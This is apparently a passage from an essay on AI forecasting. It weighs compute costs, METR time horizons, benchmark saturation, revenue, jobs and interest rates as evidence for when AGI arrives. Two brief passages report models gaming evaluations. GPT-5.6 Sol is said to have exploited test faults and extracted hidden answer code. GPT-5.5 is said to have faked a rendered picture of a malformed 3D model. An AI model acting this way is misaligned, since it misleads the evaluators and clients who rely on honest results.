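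The other resources also help mainly in this later stage. Bouchard noted that, according to Sutton, funding for fundamental AI research is hard to get, and that the author of the crucial paper might be working on a drive-through chatbot for McDonald's. Today's data centres and experts are mostly devoted to language models, and companies will move them to something else only when it looks promising.

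### What it costs to try an idea

Obscure researchers may not need a data centre. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, and adds up the compute used in the experiments reported in each innovation's original paper. About half of the innovations needed no more compute than the training of GPT-2, and about half needed no more hardware than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which fit in a single server. A quarter needed almost no compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. Barnett, who works at MIRI, concluded that limits on compute alone probably would not dramatically slow the improvement of algorithms.

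The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or between five and six days at full speed on one machine with eight chips. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* put the price of 3 × 10²³ FLOP at about $200,000 in 2025. At that price, repeating all the experiments would cost less than $30.

Barnett counted only published experiments, so these figures leave out failed attempts and most of the later work of checking that an innovation holds up in large models. That work can be essential, because some methods show their full value only at scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer. Most of the 36 innovations improved an approach that people already knew to work. Finding a new approach could involve many more failed attempts.

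Even so, the small amount of compute used to develop the Transformer weakens part of Byrnes's argument. If its inventors needed only one machine in 2017, a shortage of compute probably didn't delay the idea, and having today's compute would not have produced it much sooner. Compute did limit the scaling that followed. GPT-4's training took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half a million times as much as the Transformer experiments, and companies needed years to build up to that. A successor that benefits from scale could grow by the same factor in one or two steps, because the machines already exist.

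Barnett also found that the compute used to develop an innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. Compute per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were spending more on each innovation. One explanation is that they had already found the cheap improvements. If so, a new approach would have its own cheap improvements still to be found, and might advance quickly at first.

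### From first promise to AGI

Byrnes expects the later stage to be very short. In *Foom & Doom 1* he guesses that AGI is probably 5 to 25 years away and will come from an approach that works more like the brain. Once this approach stops looking irrelevant, he thinks reaching superintelligence (AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field) will take zero to two years, and perhaps 30 person-years of research at most. In *AI 2027*, whose scenario is based on language models, the same step takes millions of person-years. If Byrnes is right, test scores and revenue would give less than two years' warning, because the new approach would do nothing impressive any earlier.

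His main reason is that the human brain seems to rely on a fairly simple learning method. The brain's design has to fit in the genome, and people used the same brains to invent farming, computers and rockets. He expects AI based on that method to need a thousandth of the compute used to train 2022's language models. A thousandth of GPT-4's training compute is 2 × 10²² FLOP, which would cost about $13,000 at the price above.

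The brain is proof that such a method exists, but not that anyone is close to finding it. If Byrnes's method needs so little compute, hardware has not been the obstacle since at least 2019, when AlphaStar's training run used five times as much. Researchers have not discovered the method in the years since, though they could have run it, which is some evidence that it is hard to find. Byrnes's answer is that simple ideas can take a long time. Nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, despite a million-dollar prize, and the proof might still be short.

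One commenter on the essay doubted that a simple idea implies a short development. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but it still took years of research to get from that core to today's systems. The first versions of a brain-like approach would probably be inefficient too, perhaps needing a thousand times as much compute as a human lifetime of learning. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post by Byrnes, collects three estimates of how fast language models have become more efficient, which all come out at roughly three- to fourfold a year. At threefold, it would take

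ln(1,000) / ln(3) ≈ 6.3 years

to remove a thousandfold inefficiency. Byrnes thinks this rate is irrelevant, because he traces the long run of improvements to language models' dependence on data and compute, which a brain-like system would not share. Nobody can settle that before such a system exists.

But inefficiency wouldn't necessarily delay AGI by six years. The commenter estimated that a human lifetime of learning takes roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. A method that needed a thousand times as much would take 3 × 10²⁶, less than the 5 × 10²⁶ assumed in the hardware section for the largest training run of 2025. A company that recognised the method's potential could therefore train the inefficient version at once. The objection is a good reason to expect a more gradual transition, in which large companies get there first and cheaper versions follow, but not a strong reason to expect a later date.

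### One in a thousand or one in five

Towards the end of the exchange, Byrnes wrote that he would not have bothered to reply if Bouchard had said "less than 20%" instead of "less than 0.1%". He did not think AGI by 2032 was likely either, and his median was somewhat later. Treating his range of 5 to 25 years as a uniform distribution starting in mid-2025 gives a 2.5/20, or about 12%, chance of AGI by the end of 2032.

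Bouchard replied that the 0.1% was for AGI by any route, and that the claim about a successor's speed had no number attached. But a successor is one of the routes, so its probability has to fit under the same limit:

P(AGI from a successor by 2032) = P(it emerges early enough) × P(it then matures in time)

If the second factor is 20%, the first must be below 0.5% to keep the product under 0.1%. The first factor is the chance that the right approach already exists or soon will. Bouchard described that chance as basically unknowable, and someone who can't know it has no grounds for putting it below 0.5%.

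Bouchard also reported being a little over 95% confident in the 0.1% figure. Suppose that in the remaining 5% of cases the right probability is 10%, which is an invented but moderate number. The overall probability is then

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 0.6%

so a small doubt about the estimate makes it six times as large. Very low probabilities are fragile in this way, because almost any chance of having misunderstood the problem outweighs them. Going from 20% to 0.1% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 250, equivalent to eight independent observations that each halve the odds. The historical cases in the exchange come nowhere near that.

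They don't support a high probability either. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1*, who expects faster progress from language models than Byrnes does, puts the chance of AGI within a decade at around 20% if that progress stalls. Assuming the same chance every year, that is about 14% over seven years, close to the figure from Byrnes's range. Both figures are personal judgements, and Bouchard's doubts about funding and undiscovered ideas are reasons to go lower, perhaps to a few per cent.

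A forecaster whose timeline is based on language models can also include the chance that a new approach leads to AGI. For example, someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that language models will fall short of AGI, and a 10% chance that a successor would then reach it by 2032, should add five percentage points to the probability of AGI by that year.

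## Benchmark scores and the length of tasks AI can complete

A timeline based on language models needs a measure of how fast they are improving. Most tests measure this poorly because they cover a narrow range of difficulty. A new test may be too hard for every model, and a year or two later it is saturated, meaning that the best systems all score too high to be told apart. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed a scale that can cover everything from the language models of 2019 to systems far beyond today's. They did the work at METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Their measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human takes to do the task.

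### From human completion times to a curve

Kwa and colleagues at METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies by a factor of thirty. To time the tasks, METR had professionals with about five years' experience attempt them, and averaged the times of the successful attempts. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human times.

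Each model then tried each task about eight times. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to this decline for each model:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is one half. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β), or a quarter of h if β is 1. For the models in the paper, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

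METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours in a time horizon measure how hard a task is for people, and that models usually finish several times faster. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an AI can work alone for two hours, though people often read it that way. The people used for comparison are also new to the task. When METR compared contractors with the regular maintainers of its own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's reliability can vary widely from one task to another. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

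### From minutes to a working week

In three years the 50% horizon rose from a few minutes to at least 16 hours:

| Model | Release date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
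| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The figures up to Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which expanded the set to 228 tasks. METR published them before correcting a mistake in March 2026, so the more recent ones may be up to 20% too high. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the fitting procedure had penalised steep curves, and the resulting flatter curves raised the 50% horizons of strong models. The figure for Opus 4.6 includes the correction. The figure for Mythos Preview comes from The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* (2026). It is only a lower bound because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks.

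The estimated doubling time of the horizon depends on where the trend line starts. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, for models released since 2019. With the expanded set of tasks, METR got 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The older set had given 165 days for the period since 2023, so the estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. The horizon grew about 205-fold in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, or one doubling every four and a half months.

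*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out in November 2026 and added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to press coverage of the main results in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays figures from the news site The Information, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that would take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. These second-hand figures roughly agree with the earlier trend.

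### The distance to a working month

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to 167 hours, a month of working time. New employees often start to be useful after about a month, so a model with that horizon might be able to pick up the background knowledge that a job requires. Their central estimate was mid-2029, but the horizon has since grown faster than their long-run trend. Starting from 16 hours, the number of doublings needed is

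log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4

AI's time horizon must double about seven times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. Requiring an 80% success rate also makes the date later, because Mythos Preview's horizon at that rate was only about four hours, according to Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

| Target | Doublings needed | Months, doubling every 4 months | Months, doubling every 7 months |
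|---|---|---|---|
| Working month, 50% success | 3.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Working month, 80% success | 5.4 | 22 | 38 |
| Working year, 50% success | 7.0 | 28 | 49 |

Projected from March 2026, the length of tasks AI can complete at 50% success reaches a working month in spring 2027 on the faster trend or early 2028 on the slower one, and a working year in mid-2028 or spring 2030. Choosing the slower trend adds 10 to 21 months. Choosing a year instead of a month as the threshold adds 14 to 25, so two forecasters who agree about the trend can disagree about the date by two years. Starting from 40-hour tasks in September 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months gives nearly the same dates as the four-month column.

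None of these thresholds is AGI. In a note published by METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors points out that most months-long human projects involve other people, whereas all of METR's tasks were self-contained. It is therefore unclear whether a three-year horizon would describe an AI that could replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one that needs no feedback at all. The forum post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* advises against extending the lines much past one working month, because by then AI may be speeding up AI research and growth in compute may be slowing.

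The trend might also bend upwards. An AGI could do tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, and an exponential never gets there. Some forecasters therefore expect each doubling to take less time than the last. If the first takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less, then even infinitely many doublings take only

4 / 0.1 = 40 months

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the measurements cannot distinguish between such growth curves. METR found that an exponential fitted models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a fixed date. This is reasonable evidence that the past trend was exponential, but it hardly constrains the future trend. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing only the assumption about how quickly doubling times shorten can move the predicted arrival of the automated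 coder from 2028 to 2050.

### Errors in the measurement

METR measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. About 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. None of the 31 tasks was longer than 30 hours.

A few tasks can therefore have a large effect. If METR leaves out the tasks it had made public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to about 7, mostly because of four machine-learning tasks on which it did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic said it had not trained on them. Changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passes every task under 15 minutes also lowers its horizon, to 9 hours, even though its performance would be better. This happens because occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which lengthens the horizon, and there are no very long tasks on which failures would lower the far end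 of the curve.

METR also tried to correct for errors in the human times, which reduced the horizon of Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 38 minutes. That is a big drop, but it is only two-thirds of a doubling, or less than three months of growth at the recent rate. The correction barely changed the horizons of models before Opus 4.5, so it also makes recent growth look slower, which may matter more.

Cheating causes much larger errors. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting such attempts as failures, as METR usually does, gives a horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. The lowest and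 highest of these three estimates are over four and a half doublings apart, or about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate. METR considers none of them a reliable measurement, but judged from other evidence that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

Critics had already warned that the measure was fragile. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range with only 14 tasks in METR's original data. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company could raise its score by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. For most models, METR gets nearly the same 50% horizon when it uses only the private tasks, which eases the concern about leaked answers more than the concern about training on similar topics.

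*You're gonna need a bigger boat* objects that the error bars of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap, although Sonnet was obviously better. Kwa and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that an unusually hard set of tasks lowers every model's horizon together, so the trend is more certain than any single point on it. In reply to a critique, *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, an author of the METR paper explained that good tasks were expensive and that METR had made about as few as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable. That was enough to show rapid growth over six years, but not whether growth changed in the past six months.

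### Tidy tests and messy work

METR's main tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other fields, including self-driving and operating a computer by looking at the screen. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but on visual computer tasks they were 40 to 100 times shorter. A fiftyfold gap is 5.6 doublings, so if horizons in software and visual computer use both double every four months, computer use is nearly two years behind software.

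Kwa and colleagues also rated their longer tasks for "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This suggests that messiness delays when models can complete tasks of a given length, but doesn't slow their rate of improvement. However, even the messier tasks were scored automatically.

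The November update included tasks that need more judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Developers can train models on problems with checkable answers by rewarding correct ones, but it is much harder to train them this way to choose a research direction. AGI would have to do both kinds of work, so slow progress on judgement would be a good reason to expect it later than the horizon trend suggests.

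Naam makes a similar case using data on how staff at AI companies use the models. He estimates the 80% success horizon on real work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for unclear requests and faulty tools. His extrapolations from benchmarks are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. Experts working on familiar code might account for a factor of up to ten, which would still leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

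A constant 33-fold gap would be about five doublings, or a delay of 20 months at the recent rate. But Naam says the gap is widening, because the horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. If he is right, no fixed delay can correct the forecast. Four months is a short period, though, and staff may give the models harder work as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress.

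### How quickly hard tests become easy

Benchmarks other than METR's are also running out of hard tasks. Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Two of the hardest, FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3, saturated faster. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out.

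| Test | Best score at launch | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% |

The mathematics scores come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and the latest ARC-AGI-3 scores come from the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation, which runs the test, ran Astra with two different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the figure to compare with other models. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used features designed by OpenAI to manage what the model keeps in its working memory. The difference shows that a model's score can depend heavily on its harness. It isn't evidence of progress over time,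 because both scores date from the same day.

These results weaken the argument Bouchard used in the exchange with Byrnes, that language models cope badly with anything new. They are weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive. METR mostly designs tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in one or two years. If other designers do the same, most tests will saturate within about two years whether AGI is near or far, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. ARC-AGI-3 deserves more weight because its scores rose so much in six months. But the ARC Prize Foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI, and a system could do well at small games but fail at the judgement tasks in METR's update.

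Faulty questions make high scores harder to interpret. Astra's mathematics score is for a corrected set of 43 problems, because Epoch AI had to fix errors affecting 42% of all FrontierMath problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). OpenAI also found faults in SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs. It audited 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%, so a perfect programmer might score only about 84%. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a higher score might partly reflect memory.

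### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which is based on Ho and colleagues' combined scale, depends less on any single test. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the highest score rose from 125.8 (GPT-4, March 2023) to 142.3 (o1, December 2024), 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) and 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026). Epoch AI found that growth sped up by about 90% after April 2024, to about 15 points a year. From GPT-5 to Astra, it was about 16 points a year.

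The points have no obvious meaning by themselves, but they can be compared with time horizons. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Fifteen points a year would then be three doublings, or one every four months. The 17 points between GPT-5 and Astra would be 3.4 doublings. If the 50% horizon follows the same rule, it should have risen from 3 hours 34 minutes to about

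3.6 × 2^3.4 ≈ 38 hours

which is close to the working week in the press reports. The two measures thus agree about the pace of progress, but they both rely heavily on problems with checkable answers, so they could both exaggerate progress on other work.

Public models may also lag behind companies' internal ones. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's internal data, which include unreleased models, and found that the company's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR cautions that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster.

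### If compute grows more slowly

None of these extrapolations allows for a slowdown in compute growth. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) forecasts how time horizons would grow if compute grew more slowly.

They assume that an AI model's horizon depends on its effective compute, and that progress in methods depends on compute for experiments. If compute for training and compute for experiments grow at the same rate, then in the long run

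growth rate of horizon = c × growth rate of compute

where c is a constant. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon. OpenAI's compute and the horizons of its models grew at nearly the same rate between 2018 and 2025, so c is close to 1.

The formula holds only if a given increase in compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor at every scale. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose models differ in compute but use much the same methods. Ten times as much compute multiplied the horizon by about 2.8. The relationship was fairly regular over four orders of magnitude but seemed to flatten at the top of that range, and the researchers do not consider the evidence decisive. If the flattening is real, a slowdown in compute would cause longer delays.

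The slower path uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute keeps growing at about its past rate until 2028 and then slows. This delays a one-month horizon at 50% success from 2029 to 2033. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the growth they need falls in the slow period.

A slowdown around then is plausible. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a company spending up to $1 billion can buy chips within about half a year. An investment of $300 billion would require new chip factories, which take four or five years to build.

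The model's most doubtful assumption is that only compute for experiments limits the development of better methods. This rules out a feedback loop in which AI systems that do research speed up software progress without additional compute. Including human researchers in the model changes little. If their number keeps growing as before, halving compute growth reduces the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. A large workforce of AI systems could make far more difference, so the forecast applies only if AI does not take over much of the research first.

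The delay also depends on how long horizons are when the slowdown starts. Suppose compute growth halves in January 2028, immediately halving the growth rate of horizons. If the horizon was 40 hours in September 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months until the slowdown, it passes a working month well before the slowdown and reaches a working year only about four months late. If it was 16 hours in March 2026 and doubles every seven months until the slowdown, it reaches a working year more than two years late.

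## What deployed AI systems show: use, revenue, jobs and market prices

Customers also test AI systems by deciding what to pay for and how much work to hand over. These decisions are hard to use as evidence about AGI because they concern existing systems.

### Revenue, users and firms

OpenAI's annualised revenue more than tripled in 2025, from $6 billion to over $20 billion, and it may have more than tripled again in the first nine months of 2026. Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so for a fast-growing company it is well above actual revenue over the past year.

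None of the revenue figures here come from audited accounts. OpenAI's finance chief gave the company's 2025 figure, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). The latest OpenAI figure, in Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), comes from unnamed sources. The Business Times had reported just over $40 billion less than seven weeks earlier, so the two reports may not be measuring the same thing. Reuters also relied on an unnamed source for *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion* (2026).

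| Series | Earlier figure | Later figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, annualised revenue | over $20 billion (2025) | nearly $70 billion (September 2026) | Company, then press report |
| Anthropic, annualised revenue | – | over $65 billion (July 2026) | Press report |
| ChatGPT, weekly users | 400 million (February 2025) | 800 million (October 2025) | Company |
| US firms using AI | 18% (winter 2025–26) | just over 21% (second quarter of 2026) | Government survey |
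| Firms with revenue above $1 billion that are scaling up AI agents | 27% (2025) | 40% (2026) | McKinsey survey |

The Census Bureau has changed the question its survey asks about AI use. Until November 2025 it asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", and it now asks whether a firm uses AI in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve note, 2026). A firm that uses a chatbot only to write job advertisements might have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one, so the jump in reported use between the two questions isn't all growth.

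Under the old wording, the share of firms using AI grew by 68% in the year to September 2025 (Allen, 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). Under the new wording, it has grown more slowly. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share at 17% to 20% for December to early May, and TechInformed, reporting on a government working paper, puts it at just over 21% for the second quarter. This was close to what firms had predicted six months earlier, when just over 20% said they expected to be using AI.

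The measured level of AI use depends heavily on what one counts. In the winter, 18% of firms used AI, and those firms employed 32% of workers, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper. Allen notes that in another survey, 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work.

None of these shares measures how much of the work AI does. *The state of AI in 2026*, by the consultancy McKinsey, comes a little closer by asking firms about profit. Many more large firms are scaling up agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step work on their own, but the share of firms reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37%. Perhaps agents are too new to affect profit, or competition makes firms pass the savings on to customers, or agents don't save much. Only the last explanation would be a reason to expect AGI later, and the survey results don't show which explanation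 is right.

### Tests built from paid work

Adoption figures reflect both what AI can do and whether firms have started using it. Two tests measure capability separately from adoption by having professionals judge AI's results on the kind of work people are paid to do.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of AI models on tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, each taking an expert about seven hours on average. For a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts compared an AI's work with a human's without being told which was which, though they could sometimes guess because xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons.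 The graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) instead collected 240 finished projects for *Remote Labor Index*, mostly from freelancers on Upwork. They include animated advertisements, floor plans and 3D models of products. The projects took a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9, and the median price was $200. Judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent initially met this standard on 2.5% of projects.

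| | GDPval, best wins and ties | Remote Labor Index, best share of projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | 74% | 4% |
| By July 2026 | 84.9% | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | – | 41.3% |

The two measures can give very different results for the same model. GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of the GDPval comparisons, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, but completed only 6.3% of the freelance projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

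The type of work explains much of the gap. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that GDPval tasks are mostly research and writing, with text or office files as the result. The Remote Labor Index is weighted towards projects whose results judges can see or hear, and language models are weaker at images, video and 3D design. The agents also had to use free programs, because Photoshop and similar software wouldn't run in their test environment.

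Project length probably doesn't explain the difference in results, although the freelance projects are also longer. The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people more time. The models couldn't transcribe music, which a professional can do quickly, but they took only minutes to finish some artwork that takes a person hours. So METR's time horizons, which are based on the assumption that longer tasks are harder, don't describe this kind of work.

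The freelance scores then rose very quickly. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the ranking with 41.3%, and the next model had 21.3%, according to a Dutch news report, Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?*. The Center for AI Safety says the best score doubles every three months. That fits the figures so far, but a percentage can't keep doubling. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), can keep growing, and they rose about 27-fold in a little over a year:

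0.413/0.587 ÷ 0.025/0.975 ≈ 27

Another 27-fold rise would bring the odds to 19 to 1, or 95% of projects, around the end of 2027. This assumes that the remaining projects are no harder than the trend suggests. Some of the past gain came from better test conditions. The first agents had one hour per project and little relevant software, according to Brand and Burnham. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI that criticised their drafts.

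Human judges remain necessary. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas human judges accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a 3D bathroom model that was actually malformed. Detecting this required opening the 3D file, which the automated judge could not do reliably.

Rising scores on the Remote Labor Index are probably better evidence about AGI than the saturation of an ordinary test, because Mazeika and colleagues chose projects that freelancers had already sold rather than tasks just beyond the reach of current models. But they left out work that involves talking to clients, and their projects cover only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Brand and Burnham expect that even an AI with top marks on such tests would be an assistant to which people delegate tasks, because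 somebody would still have to work out what needs doing and check the results.

### Freelancers and young workers

Demand for freelancers fell well before AI could complete many whole projects. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports on a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. In the categories most exposed to language models, demand fell by about 7%. Hourly rates became a better predictor of who got hired, while education, job history and ratings became less predictive.

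By the end of that period, the best agent completed about 4% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index. Clients apparently stopped posting some jobs before AI could replace a freelancer, for example when a chatbot gave them a passable translation.

More recent figures show larger falls, but AI can't be the whole reason. According to *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, but the market as a whole also fell by 19.1%. AI also creates some work. *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study by OpenAI and Upwork, found larger budgets for AI-related projects, though both companies benefit from that finding. Huxiu reports that average pay per contract for generative AI and creative work fell by 13% in a year, while the number of contracts rose by 90%.

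The best-known evidence that AI is harming ordinary employment concerns beginners. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, economists at Stanford, compare payroll records for jobs with more and less exposure to AI. In their August 2026 update, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The gap was 13% in their first version, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). The researchers do not see a general loss of jobs, and the update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement".

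In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark to official records. They could rule out average effects on earnings or hours of more than a per cent or two. The two results are compatible, because a firm can stop hiring beginners without changing the pay or hours of its existing staff, and because the Danish records end in 2024.

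Remote work could also explain the gap among the young. Jobs that people do entirely on a computer are exposed to AI and are also the easiest to do from home. Beginners learn a lot from sitting near experienced colleagues, so a firm whose staff work from home may prefer to hire people who need less training. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this in the first version of their paper by excluding occupations that people can do remotely, and the pattern remained. The test helps, but it removes many of the jobs that AI affects most. The rise in interest rates in 2022 and the end of a hiring boom in technology are harder to rule out as explanations.

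Even if AI caused the whole gap, it would mainly show that current systems can do the simpler tasks firms used to give to beginners. AGI could also do the work of their experienced colleagues, so a gap that spread steadily to older workers would be much stronger evidence of progress toward AGI.

### What interest rates imply

Financial market prices reflect the forecasts of people with money at stake. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (2024), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that real interest rates (rates minus inflation) would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, and people who expect AI to kill them also have little reason to save. In both cases, borrowers must offer higher rates to attract lenders.

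The standard formula is

r = ρ + θg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience (including the yearly risk of dying), g is expected growth in consumption, and θ measures how quickly extra income loses its value to people as they get richer. With ρ at 1%, θ at 1 and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. If people were certain of 30% growth, it would be 31%.

Actual rates are far lower. Inflation-protected 30-year US government bonds yielded roughly 1.5% in early 2023 and 2.5% in late 2025. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) uses the same reasoning to argue that investors think AGI is improbable in the next two decades.

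The inference is weaker when investors are merely unsure. Suppose they give a probability p that, well before a 30-year bond matures, AI will have made them so rich that the repayment hardly matters to them, or will have killed them. The bond is then worth about 1 − p of what it would otherwise be worth, which raises its annual yield by

−ln(1 − p) / 30

A 50% probability would add 2.3 percentage points to interest rates, while a 20% probability would add only 0.7, which is easy to miss among the effects of government debt and central bank policy. If AI explained the whole one-point rise since 2023, the implied probability would be about 26%, but heavier government borrowing could explain the rise just as well. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors aren't confident of transformative AI within a few decades, but poor evidence that they put the probability below 20%.

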